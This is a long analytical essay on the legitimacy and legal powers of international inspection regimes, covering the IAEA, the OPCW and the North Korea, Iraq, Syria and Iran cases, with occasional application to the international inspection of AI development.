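Buchanan and Keohane doubt that state consent can make an institution legitimate, because many governments abuse their own citizens and have no legitimacy to pass on. Requiring every state's consent would also give tyrannies a veto. They reject the demand for global democracy because there is no worldwide public that could run it. They propose a standard that requires less than full justice, so that people with different ideas of justice could share it. It presumes that democratic states continue to consent and sets further conditions on the institution itself.

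- **Minimal moral acceptability.** The institution must not persist in violating the least controversial human rights, such as the right to physical security. An inspectorate that gave whistleblowers' names to governments that jail them would fail.
- **Comparative benefit.** It must provide benefits that states could not get otherwise. Its claim weakens if a feasible alternative would do significantly better.
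- **Institutional integrity.** Its conduct must not depart grossly from its own procedures and goals. Buchanan and Keohane cite the UN's Oil-for-Food Programme, under which Iraq sold $64.2 billion of oil to 248 companies to pay for humanitarian goods. More than half of the companies involved in the programme paid illegal surcharges or kickbacks.
- **Accountability.** Someone must have standards to judge the institution by, the information to apply them and the power to impose costs on it. It also matters who that someone is. The World Bank was highly accountable, but to its largest donors.

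Buchanan and Keohane treat the first three conditions as factors that strengthen an institution's claim to legitimacy, not as strict requirements. An institution might fall short on one of them and still be legitimate if the alternative were bad enough and the institution had the means and the will to improve. This makes the standard fairly flexible for AI, since people who expect unregulated AI to end in catastrophe could excuse almost any fault in an inspection body, while people who think the danger is exaggerated would excuse very little.

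Dietrich's point about interests is a problem here too. An accountant may be honest and better with money than her neighbour, yet have no right to manage the neighbour's savings. Similarly, a useful and decent inspectorate might have no right to inspect. Buchanan and Keohane answer that global institutions produce their benefits only if members treat the rules as binding. A state that gains security from inspections abroad while refusing them at home undermines the arrangement it benefits from. This is a good answer to a free rider, but a weaker one to a state that never joined. Buchanan and Keohane also claim less for these institutions than governments claim for themselves. In their view, a legitimate institution gives its members moral reasons to comply, but does not necessarily have a right to use force.

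Secrecy is a more practical difficulty. Outsiders can rarely see for themselves whether an institution meets the three conditions, so Buchanan and Keohane want it to publish enough for journalists, researchers and campaign groups to judge. If it refuses, outsiders should be suspicious. AI inspectors would have to keep much of what they saw secret because rivals would want to steal it. They could still publish their procedures, their reasons and the number of visits that governments refused, and let reviewers from several countries examine the rest. Buchanan and Keohane allow exceptions to transparency, but outsiders would still have to take the details of a contested finding on trust.

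### Risks imposed on people abroad

A farmer in Kenya cannot vote in the United States or China, but he could die in a pandemic that someone started with the help of an AI system developed in either country. Buchanan and Keohane see a deep flaw in democracies, whose governments answer to their own people and not to everyone whose interests they seriously affect. They argue that global institutions may therefore constrain democracies, so that voters cannot ignore the worst harms their choices do to foreigners.

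A domestic comparison shows how this could support inspection without consent. A woman stores explosives in her cellar. She may not expose her neighbours to a serious risk of death for her own benefit, and they don't have to wait for an explosion before they complain. They can also fairly ask for evidence that she is being careful, and her own word isn't enough because she would be judging her own case. She therefore owes them an independent check, whether or not she consents to it, as long as the burden is small compared with the harm the check could prevent.

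Some critics of the consent rule would welcome this conclusion. *Against Consent* (Guzman, 2012) argues that international law is too committed to consent. Guzman's earlier working paper, *The Consent Problem in International Law* (2011), explains that the rule favours the status quo, since a state that benefits from the present situation can refuse a change that would help nearly everyone else. Besson replies that democratic states need not decide selfishly, because their citizens also have moral concerns that reach beyond the border. That is true, but it does not protect the Kenyan farmer if those citizens do not share his concern. He is helped more by Buchanan and Keohane's example of an institution that exists to restrain unjust wars, which does not lose its legitimacy because a democracy waging such a war objects to it.

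Sceptics can point out that every state imposes risks on foreigners, for example by burning coal or keeping an army. If any risk were enough to entitle an inspection body to be obeyed, no government could refuse an inspector, and powerful states would have a permanent pretext for entering weak ones. One could restrict the argument to grave and irreversible harms, but experts disagree about whether AI poses a risk of such harms, and someone would need the authority to settle the question.

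A woman who keeps explosives at home owes it to her neighbours to let someone check them, but this doesn't entitle any particular neighbour to break down her door. In a town, the law gives the job of checking to the fire service. Between states, only a treaty or the UN Security Council could assign it. The Council imposed inspections on Iraq after the 1991 Gulf War, but the United States and China can each veto any such decision about themselves. Trying to force inspectors into a nuclear-armed state would also probably create more risk than it removed.

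The argument from imposed risk can therefore justify a duty to accept some adequate check, but not forced inspection of a great power. A government that rejected every proposed inspection scheme could not defend itself by saying that its data centres were nobody else's business, and other states would have good grounds to criticise it and withhold cooperation.

### Unequal treatment and democratic control

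Inspection bodies rarely treat all their members alike. The nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty lets five states keep weapons that it forbids to the others, and an AI treaty might similarly let two or three states train larger models than anyone else. If authority rests on consent, a state that knowingly accepted such a bargain cannot object to the inequality alone, but it can object if it had no real choice. On Raz's account, a small state may do better by following the inspectors even if a large one is exempt. The exemption reduces the benefit, however, because the small state learns less about the neighbour it fears most.

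Buchanan and Keohane's integrity condition rules out hidden favouritism more easily than open privilege. They cite Randall Stone's finding that in the 1990s the International Monetary Fund relaxed its lending conditions for countries with rich and powerful patrons. An inspectorate that promised equal treatment and then went easy on its largest funder would fail the condition in the same way. If the treaty openly gave that funder special rights, the inspectorate could meet the condition by applying the treaty faithfully. Buchanan and Keohane concede that people will disagree about how unfair an institution can be before it loses legitimacy. The argument from imposed risk gives the least support to privilege for powerful states, because it calls for the closest inspection of whoever creates the greatest danger. For AI, that would probably mean the states with the most computing power.

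The other complaint is that nobody elected the inspectors. Consent partly answers this where an elected parliament approved the treaty and can still withdraw from it. Raz's theory has more trouble answering it. Hershovitz (2003) argues in *Legitimacy, Democracy and Razian Authority* that the normal justification thesis does not capture what makes a democratic authority legitimate. Citizens may owe obedience to a law because they all had an equal say in it, even if an unelected expert would have served them better. An accurate inspectorate could thus pass Raz's test and still lack a source of legitimacy that a parliament has. This gap matters more when inspectors order a country to stop a project its voters support than when they count chips.

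Buchanan and Keohane would rely on democratic governments and independent critics to check the body, which would give the public less control than voters have over their own governments but more than they would have over a secret bureaucracy. According to the argument from imposed risk, the complaint also applies to a state that rejects inspectors. An American majority can speak for Americans, but it has no mandate from the people abroad who would share the risk.

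## What inspectors may demand under existing treaties

International inspectors have only the powers that states have given them in writing. The IAEA's powers come from Article XII of its Statute, a 1972 model safeguards agreement and a 1997 model Additional Protocol. The OPCW's come from the Chemical Weapons Convention and its annexes. Factory owners are not parties to these agreements, so each state also needs domestic laws that require owners to let inspectors in.

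### Declarations and routine inspections

Article XII of the IAEA Statute gives inspectors "access at all times to all places and data" that they need to account for nuclear material. But the article applies only to projects that the agency assists and to arrangements in which the parties have asked for safeguards. A state can therefore join the IAEA without admitting an inspector. The duty to admit them usually comes from the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which requires every party without nuclear weapons to conclude a safeguards agreement with the agency.

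These agreements follow the IAEA's *The Structure and Content of Agreements Between the Agency and States* (1972), known as INFCIRC/153. The state accepts safeguards on all nuclear material in its peaceful activities, and the IAEA has the right and the obligation to apply them. In return, the agreement places many limits on what inspectors may do.

The process starts with bookkeeping. Suppose a state has a plant that makes plutonium fuel. The operator records what comes in and goes out, and the state reports each month's changes within 30 days of the month's end. From time to time the operator counts what is physically there. If the plant began the year with 500 kg of plutonium, received 200 kg and shipped 250 kg, it should have 450 kg left. If the count finds 449 kg, the missing kilogram is "material unaccounted for", and the IAEA has to state how accurate that figure is.

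The IAEA treats 8 kg of plutonium as roughly enough for one bomb, so a missing kilogram would probably pass as measurement error. Larger plants are harder to check by measurement. If a plant processes 8,000 kg a year and its measurements are off by 1%, inspectors cannot tell from the accounts alone whether 80 kg is missing. They therefore also seal containers and install cameras, which show whether anyone has moved the material between visits.

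On a routine inspection, the inspectors compare the reports with the plant's records, make their own measurements and check the seals. They may go only to "strategic points" that the state and the agency have agreed in advance. They normally give 24 hours' notice at a plant with plutonium or uranium enriched above 5%, and a week's notice at most others, but they can make some visits unannounced. State officials may accompany them. The inspectors may not operate any equipment or give orders to the staff, and they must keep commercial secrets. The state can reject any inspector, and the agency must then propose someone else. If repeated rejections impede the inspections, the Director General can take the matter to the Board.

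The model agreement even caps the inspectors' time. A reactor gets at most a sixth of a "man-year", or 50 inspector-days a year, because the agreement counts a man-year as 300 days. For a plant with plutonium or highly enough enriched uranium, the cap is

30 × √E inspector-days a year,

where E is the plant's inventory or its annual throughput, whichever is greater, in a unit that for plutonium equals one kilogram. The cap never falls below 450 days. With 500 kg, the fuel plant could receive about 670 inspector-days a year. A plant with four times as much plutonium could receive only twice as many.

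In practice, visits are fairly rare. El Balad's *الوكالة الذرية تكشف الحساب النووي للعالم*, an Egyptian news report on the agency's results for 2025, reports nearly 3,000 field verifications at more than 1,400 facilities and other locations, an average of about two visits per location. Between visits, the agency does much of its monitoring with instruments. According to Xinhua's *IAEA safeguards symposium opens with focus on innovation, resilience, shared responsibility* (2026), it maintained nearly 1,400 cameras and verified more than 24,000 seals in 2025. It also collected nearly 1,000 samples and acquired more than 2,800 satellite images.

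### Looking for what a state has not declared

Inspectors cannot find a secret nuclear plant by checking the accounts of a declared one. After the 1991 Gulf War exposed Iraq's hidden weapons programme, the IAEA's members negotiated the Additional Protocol. The agency's Board approved the model text, INFCIRC/540, in May 1997. A state that adopts the protocol must declare much more, including uranium mines, exports of specialised equipment and fuel research that uses no nuclear material.

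The protocol also gives inspectors "complementary access" to places they do not routinely inspect. They can ask for it to confirm that a site contains no undeclared material or to resolve a question about the state's declaration. Inspectors must give at least 24 hours' notice to visit a location that the state has not declared, according to the Congressional Research Service's *States' Obligations Under Additional Protocols to IAEA Comprehensive Safeguards Agreements*. For some visits at declared facilities, two hours is enough.

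Inspectors may not search the country at will. Article 4 of the protocol forbids the IAEA to check declarations "mechanistically or systematically". At a location the state never declared, inspectors first take environmental samples, such as swabs of dust, which can reveal tiny traces of uranium or plutonium. They can use other methods there only if the samples do not resolve the question. A state that cannot provide access to such a location must make every reasonable effort to satisfy the IAEA at a neighbouring place or by other means.

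Article 7 also lets the state ask for managed access, meaning entry under agreed limits that protect commercial secrets, safety or information that would help someone build a weapon. For example, the operator could cover a control panel before the inspectors walk past it. But the limits must not prevent the inspectors from credibly establishing that the place contains no undeclared material, even to protect a trade secret.

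States do not have to adopt the protocol. El Balad reports that the IAEA applied safeguards in 190 states in 2025 (Xinhua gives 191). Of these, 182 had comprehensive agreements, which cover all their peaceful nuclear material, and 138 of those also had the protocol in force. For those 138, the agency can try to establish that all nuclear material in the country remained in peaceful use, which it calls the broader conclusion. According to the European Union's *EU Statement on Agenda item 5(c)* (2026), it had reached that conclusion for 75 states and was still evaluating 63.

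For another 32 states, which had no protocol, the IAEA could conclude only that their declared nuclear material remained in peaceful use. It could draw no conclusion about 11 other states, which have little or no such material and still use an outdated agreement that exempts them from most of the usual procedures.

Without the protocol, inspectors who suspect an undeclared site need a special inspection. Under paragraph 73 of the model agreement, the agency can ask for one if the state's information is not adequate for the agency to do its job. Paragraph 77 then requires the two sides to consult at once and lets inspectors go to additional places "in agreement with the State", so inspectors need the consent of the state they suspect.

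If a state refuses a special inspection by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the disagreement can go to arbitration or, in urgent cases, to the agency's Board of Governors. The IAEA has rarely used its power to request these inspections. Romania invited one in 1992, after its communist government had fallen, and North Korea refused one in 1993.

### Which decisions bind the state

Three paragraphs of the IAEA's model agreement cover what happens when negotiations between the state and the inspectors fail.

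Under paragraph 18, if the Board decides that an action by the state is "essential and urgent" to verify that nobody has diverted material to weapons, it can call upon the state to take that action without delay. The decision needs only a simple majority, and the Board does not have to wait for arbitration, even if the state has already asked for it. In its resolution *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran*, the Board recalled earlier decisions in which it had used the words "essential and urgent" against Iran.

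Lawyers can argue about whether a call under paragraph 18 is an order. The paragraph allows the Board to "call upon" the state, a phrase that in diplomacy often means only an appeal, and it does not add that the state shall comply. But the same sentence refers to "the required action" and makes the call apply even while a dispute is pending, which would be odd if the state could decline. The more natural reading is that the state must act without waiting for the dispute to be settled.

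Under paragraph 19, the Board can act if it finds that the agency "is not able to verify that there has been no diversion". It does not have to find that the state has built a weapon, or even that any material is missing. A state that keeps inspectors away from its stockpile therefore cannot escape a finding by pointing to a lack of proof. The agency gave Iran a warning of this kind in January 2026, according to the IAEA (2026). Some civil courts similarly assume that records a party withholds would have hurt its case.

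When the Board acts on such a finding, it must give the state every reasonable opportunity to reassure it. The Board may report the state to the UN Security Council, but the agreement does not require it to. If the Board finds actual non-compliance under Article XII of the Statute, it must report the state, and the *Agreement Governing the Relationship Between the United Nations and the IAEA* (1957) repeats this duty. Neither text sets a deadline for making the finding, so a Board that wants to avoid a confrontation can ask for another report and postpone the question until its next meeting.

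Paragraph 22 provides for binding arbitration. Each side names an arbitrator, and those two choose a third. If one side does not name an arbitrator within 30 days, the other can ask the President of the International Court of Justice to do so, so a state cannot block the case by refusing to take part. Any decision needs the agreement of two of the three arbitrators and binds both the state and the agency.

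The arbitration paragraph exempts findings under paragraph 19 and the steps the Board takes because of them. A state cannot ask arbitrators to overturn the Board's finding that the agency could not verify its material. Nor can it sue the IAEA at the International Court of Justice, where only states can be parties, so the Board's finding is final under the agreement. The exemption does not include paragraph 18, so a state that thinks an urgent call for action was unjustified can take it to arbitration, but it has to comply in the meantime.

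Even the Board's final decision has less force than a court ruling, which bailiffs can enforce. If the Board finds under paragraph 19 that inspectors could not do their job, it can refer the case to other bodies and withhold the agency's own assistance, but the inspectors gain no new means of access.

### Challenge inspections under the Chemical Weapons Convention

Most of the OPCW's work is also routine. States declare their chemical weapons and the plants that handle certain chemicals, and inspectors check those sites. In its first seventeen years, the OPCW carried out more than 5,000 inspections in 86 countries. If a member suspects cheating, Article IX of the Chemical Weapons Convention lets it demand an inspection of any place in any other member's territory, a power that the IAEA has never had.

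The accused state has agreed to this in advance and has no right to refuse. Members should first try to clear up their doubts through consultation, though they may skip this step. A state that receives a question has ten days to answer it. The first deadlines below come from Article IX, and those after the inspectors' arrival come from Part X of the convention's Verification Annex.

1. A member sends its request to the Executive Council and the Director-General at the same time. It has to name the site and explain its suspicion.
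2. The Director-General checks that the request is complete and passes it to the accused state at least 12 hours before the inspectors arrive in the country.
3. The Council has 12 hours after receiving the request to stop the inspection, and it can do so only if it considers the request frivolous, abusive or clearly beyond the scope of the convention.
4. Within 12 hours of the inspectors' arrival, the state must start recording every vehicle that leaves the site. Within 36 hours it must bring the inspectors to the edge of the site.
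5. If the two sides disagree about where the boundary of the site runs, they have up to 72 hours to negotiate. The state must let the inspectors inside no later than 108 hours after they arrived in the country.
6. The inspection can last up to 84 hours, or longer if the state agrees.

If everyone uses all the time allowed, about eight and a half days pass between the notice and the end of the inspection, including four and a half between the inspectors' arrival and their entry. Those four and a half days are long enough to burn papers or drive away equipment, though the inspectors watch the exits for part of that time and chemical residues are harder to remove than files.

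Stopping a chemical weapons inspection takes the votes of three-quarters of all the Council's members, or 31 of 41. Neither the accuser nor the accused may take part in the decision. If both sit on the Council, 39 members remain, and the inspection goes ahead if at least nine of them don't vote against it. Under the treaty banning nuclear tests, which is not yet in force, an inspection goes ahead only if at least 30 of its council's 51 members approve it. Abstentions by doubtful or timid governments would therefore help a chemical inspection proceed but could block a nuclear one.

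Once inside, the inspectors have to accept managed access, which allows the state to remove sensitive papers, cover equipment and log off its computers. The state can limit the analysis of samples to whether they contain chemicals relevant to the convention. It can also ask the inspectors to choose a set number of buildings at random to inspect. If the site has 50 buildings and the inspectors choose 10, they have a one in five chance of finding a weapons laboratory hidden in a single building. If the state has spread the work over five buildings, their chance of finding at least one is about 69%. A state that gives less than full access must make every reasonable effort to settle the suspicion in another way.

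The inspectors report the facts and how well the state cooperated, so a government that hides too much from them should expect every member to read about it. The Executive Council then considers whether anyone has broken the convention and whether the accuser abused its right to request an inspection. It can recommend measures to the assembly of all members. If the request was abusive, the Council can consider making the accuser pay part of the cost.

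As far as the public record shows, no state has requested a challenge inspection since the Chemical Weapons Convention came into force in 1997, even during the chemical attacks in Syria. One plausible reason is that an accuser may have to reveal its intelligence. If the inspectors find nothing, the accuser is embarrassed and has helped to clear its rival's name. The rival may also request an inspection in return. Governments can raise their doubts with less risk in private or through other OPCW procedures.

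The power to demand an inspection may deter cheating even if nobody uses it, as its supporters can argue. But nobody can tell from the absence of requests whether potential cheats fear an inspection or have concluded that one will never come. The convention's strongest claim to authority over its members therefore depends on a procedure they have only practiced in exercises.

### How inspectors get into private premises

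The Chemical Weapons Convention requires the American government to let inspectors into private chemical plants, but the treaty alone does not bind the companies that own them. Without a domestic law requiring access, a company in Ohio could turn inspectors away.

Under the Chemical Weapons Convention Implementation Act, which Congress passed in 1998, officials must first ask the owner of a site for consent to inspect it. The owner may refuse without giving a reason, and the government must then seek a warrant from a federal magistrate judge. A routine inspection requires an administrative warrant, which the government can get without suspecting the company of wrongdoing. For a challenge inspection, the government needs a criminal search warrant and must show probable cause, meaning reasonable grounds to believe that a search will turn up evidence of a crime.

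Once an American judge has issued a warrant for an OPCW inspection, American officials can enforce it against the company. The OPCW has no such power itself, but it can rely on a domestic court's power whenever the government wants the inspection to happen. An inspection body's authority over companies can therefore be much stronger than its authority over states.

Getting a criminal warrant could be difficult, however. Suppose Russia requests a challenge inspection of the plant in Ohio based on secret intelligence. It may be unwilling to show an American judge its evidence, and the judge may refuse the warrant. Part X of the convention's Verification Annex addresses this problem by letting a state take account of its constitutional rules on searches and property, as long as it still allows as much access as it can. The United States would then have to offer some other way to resolve the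 suspicion.

The act's national security exception is harder to reconcile with the convention. It lets the President deny a request to inspect any facility if he determines that the inspection may threaten national security. Article IX allows a state to protect secret equipment and information unrelated to chemical weapons, but not to turn inspectors away. The convention also forbids reservations to its articles, so the United States could not have attached this exception when it ratified. A President who used this power would comply with American law but put the United States in breach of the treaty. Under Article 27 of the Vienna Convention, a state cannot use its domestic law to justify breaking a treaty. The act also forbids sending samples from American sites to laboratories abroad, which makes it harder for other states to trust the results.

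Any other government could write the same exception into its law, and if many did, inspectors would lose the right to inspect "anywhere" and could go only where the host had no objection. In defense of the exception, many senators distrusted the convention, and its supporters may have had to accept some hard terms. The Senate approved it in 1997 by 74 votes to 26, only seven more votes than it needed.

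The United States wrote its exception to IAEA inspections into the treaty. Its version of the Additional Protocol excludes access to activities "with direct national security significance" and to related places and information. Refusing access on that ground breaks neither American nor international law. The United States was more honest here than with its chemical weapons exception, but inspectors can demand less as a result.

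Inspectors still need prompt access for visits that the exception does not cover. The IAEA must notify the American government at least 24 hours before its inspectors arrive. According to LegalFix's copy of the regulations, the government then sends the site's owner a written notice, and the site prepares by identifying any national security information it holds. If the owner refuses entry, the government must seek an administrative warrant, under a rule reproduced by CustomsMobile. Australia's chemical weapons law allows warrants to be issued by telephone (Australian Government, 1994), which presumably helps when inspectors are about to arrive.

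### States that choose what inspectors see

Safeguards inspectors can demand little of China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States, which the Non-Proliferation Treaty recognises as nuclear-weapon states. The treaty does not require them to accept safeguards, but all five have done so under what the IAEA calls voluntary offer agreements. Each state offers a list of facilities, and the agency decides which of them to inspect. The state can later withdraw material or take a facility off the list.

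These agreements began as a concession to business. In the 1960s, industrial countries without nuclear weapons, such as West Germany and Japan, complained that inspectors would burden their companies and learn their secrets while American competitors faced no inspections. In December 1967, President Johnson offered to open American nuclear facilities to the IAEA, except those with direct national security significance.

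Inspecting the five nuclear-weapon states does little to prevent the spread of weapons, because these states are already allowed to have them. The IAEA has a limited budget and selects only a few of the facilities that the states offer for inspection. El Balad reports that the agency concluded for 2025 that nuclear material in the selected facilities had remained in peaceful use or that the state had withdrawn it as the agreement allowed. The agency drew no conclusion about the other facilities.

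States without nuclear weapons have a smaller exception. Paragraph 14 of the model agreement lets them take material out of safeguards for a non-explosive military use, such as a submarine reactor. The state must agree on the arrangements with the IAEA and promise not to make weapons from the material, but the agency has no right to approve the military project or see its secrets. The Australian Embassy and Permanent Mission to the United Nations in Vienna says consultations are continuing on such an arrangement for Australia's planned nuclear-powered submarines.

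The Chemical Weapons Convention applies the same rules to all its members. The United States and Russia had to declare their chemical weapons stockpiles, the two largest in the world, and destroy them under inspection. A small state has the same right as they do to request a challenge inspection. On paper, this equal treatment makes the OPCW more like a court than the IAEA is. The IAEA is more like a court in how it settles disputes, because its safeguards agreements provide for binding arbitration, while a dispute under the Convention can go to the International Court of Justice only if both sides agree.

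| | IAEA | OPCW |
|---|---|---|
| Jurisdiction without case-by-case consent | **Partial.** States with comprehensive agreements consent to routine inspections in advance, and the 138 with the Additional Protocol also accept wider access. A special inspection needs the state's agreement or a decision by the Board. Nuclear-weapon states choose which facilities to offer. | **Strong on paper, untested in practice.** Every member consents in advance to challenge inspections anywhere on its territory, and blocking one takes 31 of 41 votes. No state is known to have requested one, and American law lets the President refuse. |
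| Final rulings | **Strong on a narrow question.** A state cannot take to arbitration the Board's finding that the agency was unable to rule out diversion. Arbitrators can settle most other disputes with binding effect. | **Weak.** The Executive Council reviews the inspectors' report and the assembly can act on it, but the United States has maintained that each state makes the final decision on compliance. No court or tribunal can settle the matter unless both sides agree. |

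## What happens when a state refuses inspection

When a state keeps inspectors out, they cannot force their way in. They report the refusal to their headquarters, and other governments then hold a series of votes on the case. The IAEA's full process has six steps.

1. The Director General tries to settle the matter with the state, often for years, and reports to the Board of Governors.
2. The Board votes on whether the state has broken its safeguards agreement, or whether the agency can no longer rule out a diversion to weapons. A simple majority decides, and nobody has a veto.
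3. The Board votes to report the state to the UN Security Council, either together with the finding or much later.
4. The Council's 15 members decide whether to discuss the case. This takes nine votes, and again nobody has a veto.
5. The Council votes on what to do. This also takes nine votes, but any of the five permanent members can defeat the proposal by voting against it.
6. If the Council adopts sanctions, customs officers and banks in each country have to apply them. If it authorises force, willing governments have to supply it.

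A chemical weapons case follows a similar path through the OPCW. Members of either organisation can also suspend the state's rights within it without waiting for the Security Council.

### Chapter VII and the veto

The Security Council's power at the fifth step comes from Chapter VII of the UN Charter. The Council must first find a threat to the peace, a breach of the peace or an act of aggression under Article 39. The Charter does not define these terms, so the Council can treat a refused inspection as a threat if enough of its members vote to. It can then cut the state's trade, transport and diplomatic relations under Article 41, or authorise military action under Article 42. Article 25 obliges all UN members to carry out the Council's decisions, and Article 103 puts that duty above their obligations under other treaties.

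The UN Security Council can order inspections in a state that never signed an inspection treaty or has left one. Every member accepted the Council's powers when it joined the UN, so the Council has something close to the jurisdiction of a court that doesn't need a state's consent in each case. But a court must rule on a valid claim, while the Council can discuss a referral and take no action.

China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States hold vetoes on the Security Council. By long practice, an abstention does not count as a veto. A permanent member can veto measures against itself, because the Charter requires parties to a dispute to abstain only on decisions about peaceful settlement. Since 2022 the General Assembly has had to meet within ten working days of any veto, according to Global Issues' *UN Member States weigh latest Security Council veto, this time on Iran*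 (2026). The vetoing country can expect public criticism there, but the Assembly cannot override the veto.

### North Korea and the exit clause

In 1992 North Korea told the IAEA that it had separated about 90 grams of plutonium in a single operation. The agency analysed samples from the Yongbyon site and concluded that there had been several operations, so the true quantity could have been much larger. American satellite photographs showed two places nearby where North Korea seemed to have hidden the resulting waste. On 9 February 1993 the agency asked for a special inspection of both. North Korea refused, calling them military sites, and on 12 March it gave notice that it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

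On 1 April the Board voted 28 to 2, with 4 abstentions, to find North Korea in non-compliance and report it to the Security Council. China and Libya voted against. In May the Council voted 13 to none, with China and Pakistan abstaining, to call on North Korea to reconsider and admit the inspectors, but it imposed no sanctions.

Article X of the Non-Proliferation Treaty allows a party to withdraw if it "decides that extraordinary events" related to the treaty have endangered its supreme interests. It must explain those events and give three months' notice to the other parties and the Security Council. The state judges this for itself, and nobody has to approve its reasons. The notice period mainly gives other governments time to bargain or threaten. The safeguards agreement lasts only while the state belongs to the treaty, so it ends when the withdrawal takes effect. Under Article 70 of the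 Vienna Convention, the state remains responsible for breaches it committed before it left, but there are no longer any inspectors to investigate them.

North Korea suspended its withdrawal from the Non-Proliferation Treaty on 11 June 1993, a day before it would have taken effect. Under a 1994 deal with the United States, it froze its plutonium production in return for fuel oil and a promise of two power reactors, and IAEA inspectors monitored the freeze for eight years. The deal collapsed in late 2002 after the United States accused North Korea of secretly working on uranium enrichment, and North Korea expelled the inspectors that December. On 10 January 2003 it announced that it would leave the treaty the next day, saying that it had already served all but one day of its notice in 1993. The treaty's members have never agreed on whether this withdrawal was valid.

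In February 2003 the IAEA Board again reported North Korea to the UN Security Council, by 31 votes to none with 2 abstentions. The Council imposed sanctions only in 2006, after North Korea had tested missiles and then a nuclear bomb. North Korea carried out five more nuclear tests by 2017. In 2024 Russia vetoed the renewal of the panel of experts that monitored the sanctions.

The inspectors caught North Korea in a false declaration, but votes by the International Atomic Energy Agency's board and the UN Security Council did not get them into the two waste sites. The inspectors achieved the most during the eight years when North Korea was receiving something in return.

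### Iraq under compulsion

Iraq shows how much inspectors can do when the Security Council is united. After Iraq's defeat in the Gulf War, the Council adopted resolution 687 under Chapter VII on 3 April 1991. It required Iraq to give up its chemical and biological weapons, its missiles with a range of more than 150 km and any material for nuclear weapons. The Council set up the UN Special Commission (UNSCOM) to handle the chemical, biological and missile programmes and assigned the nuclear programme to the IAEA. Iraq formally accepted these terms, but they were a condition of the ceasefire, and a trade embargo would stay in place until it disarmed.

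UN inspectors in Iraq could go anywhere without notice and brought their own helicopters. Even so, Iraqi soldiers held one team in a Baghdad car park for four days in September 1991 because the inspectors refused to give back documents about the nuclear weapons programme. Iraq then let them leave with the documents.

By 1998 UNSCOM had supervised the destruction of 48 long-range missiles, more than 38,000 chemical munitions and 690 tonnes of chemical agents. The IAEA had removed the uranium that Iraq could have used in a bomb and demolished key buildings of the nuclear programme.

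For four years, the inspectors failed to establish that Iraq had made biological weapons. They had visited the main factory, Al Hakam, which Iraq described as an animal feed plant. They found better evidence in import records, which showed that Iraq had bought tonnes more bacterial growth medium than its hospitals could use. In July 1995, Iraq admitted producing biological agents. It admitted putting them into weapons only after Hussein Kamel, who had run the weapons programmes, defected in August.

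Iraq had also secretly destroyed many weapons in 1991 without keeping proper records. It could not later prove that it had destroyed them, so it appeared to be hiding weapons that no longer existed. In December 1998 the inspectors left Iraq just before the United States and the United Kingdom bombed it for four days, and Iraq did not let inspectors back in for almost four years.

Inspectors returned to Iraq in November 2002, under a resolution that all 15 Security Council members supported. On 7 March 2003 Mohamed ElBaradei, then head of the IAEA, told the Council that his inspectors had found no evidence of a revived nuclear weapons programme. He added that documents about Iraqi purchases of uranium from Niger were not authentic. Hans Blix, who led the other inspectors, reported that Iraq was cooperating more and destroying missiles that exceeded the permitted range. He still had many open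 questions and asked for months to settle them.

The United States and the United Kingdom failed to win the Security Council's support for an ultimatum and invaded Iraq on 20 March 2003, arguing that earlier resolutions already authorised force. American-led search teams later found no stockpiles of banned weapons. The inspectors had been closer to the truth than the two governments' intelligence services. On Raz's account of authority, the governments would have done better to defer to the inspectors, but no one could make them.

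### Syria before and after the fall of its government

Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in September 2013, weeks after a chemical attack near Damascus and under threat of American air strikes. The attack killed more than 1,400 civilians, according to *US envoy welcomes restoration of Syria's rights at chemical weapons watchdog* (Sio, 2026). A joint OPCW-UN mission oversaw the destruction of Syria's declared stockpile by August 2014.

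Syria gave inspectors some access, but it also gave them a false declaration and went on using chemical weapons. The Security Council had warned in 2013 that it would act under Chapter VII if Syria did not comply. When Western governments proposed sanctions in February 2017, Russia and China vetoed them. Later that year Russian vetoes ended a joint UN–OPCW investigation into who was responsible for the attacks. In 2018 the OPCW's members voted to have its secretariat identify the attackers, a decision Russia could oppose but not veto.

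The new investigators concluded in 2020 that the Syrian air force had carried out three chemical attacks in March 2017. The OPCW's Executive Council gave Syria 90 days to declare the chemical weapons it still had. Syria did not, and in April 2021 the assembly suspended some of its rights. Asharq Al-Awsat reported the vote as 87 to 15, with 34 abstentions. The motion needed two-thirds of the votes, excluding abstentions, and received 85%. Syria could no longer vote in the assembly or the Executive Council, but it kept all its duties under the convention. No member had received such a penalty before, according to Naharnet's *Chemical weapons watchdog reinstates Syria's voting rights* (2026).

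Losing Syria's vote at the OPCW did not lead President Bashar al-Assad to give up his hidden weapons. Rebels overthrew him in December 2024, and the new government opened undeclared sites to inspectors. In May 2026 the OPCW announced the discovery of dozens of chemical bombs and rockets. Assad had declared 26 sites, and the OPCW believes there were roughly 100 more, according to i24NEWS's *OPCW restores Syria's voting rights at chemical weapons watchdog* (2026).

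On 9 July 2026 the Executive Council restored Syria's rights by consensus. Sixty-seven states sponsored the decision, according to *The Restoration of Syria's Institutional Rights* (Abdulghany, 2026). The remaining weapons had not yet been destroyed, and the Council specified that its decision set no precedent, the Arabic newspaper Al-Araby Al-Jadeed reported. The prospect of regaining its rights may have given the new government another reason to cooperate. But the inspectors got into the hidden sites because the government had changed, which happened more than three years after the suspension.

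### Iran from the finding to the restored sanctions

The Security Council first imposed sanctions on Iran in 2006, after the IAEA's Board reported it for failing to cooperate with an investigation. Under a 2015 deal with six powers, Iran accepted limits on its nuclear programme and the Council lifted the sanctions. The United States left the deal in 2018, and Iran then gradually exceeded the limits.

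Inspectors had found traces of uranium at places that Iran had never declared. Since 2019 Iran has not given "technically credible answers" about where the material came from and where it is now, according to Ynetnews' *UN nuclear watchdog board demands urgent Iran cooperation* (2026). On 12 June 2025 the Board voted 19 to 3, with 11 abstentions, to find Iran in non-compliance. It did not yet adopt the further resolution needed to report Iran to the Security Council.

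Israel began bombing Iranian nuclear facilities the next day, and the United States struck three sites on 22 June. The IAEA stopped its work when the attacks began and withdrew all its inspectors for their safety at the end of the month. On 2 July Iran's president signed a law suspending cooperation with the agency. An IAEA report of 13 November 2026, which the Iranian news site Tabnak published in Persian, gives this chronology.

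France, Germany and the United Kingdom then used a mechanism called snapback. The negotiators of the 2015 deal had foreseen that Russia or China might veto new sanctions, so they arranged for the old sanctions to return 30 days after a party to the deal complained of a serious breach, unless the Council voted to keep them lifted. Any permanent member could veto that vote. The three governments complained in August 2025. On 19 September a resolution to keep the sanctions lifted received only 4 of the 15 votes, and the sanctions returned at the end of the month.

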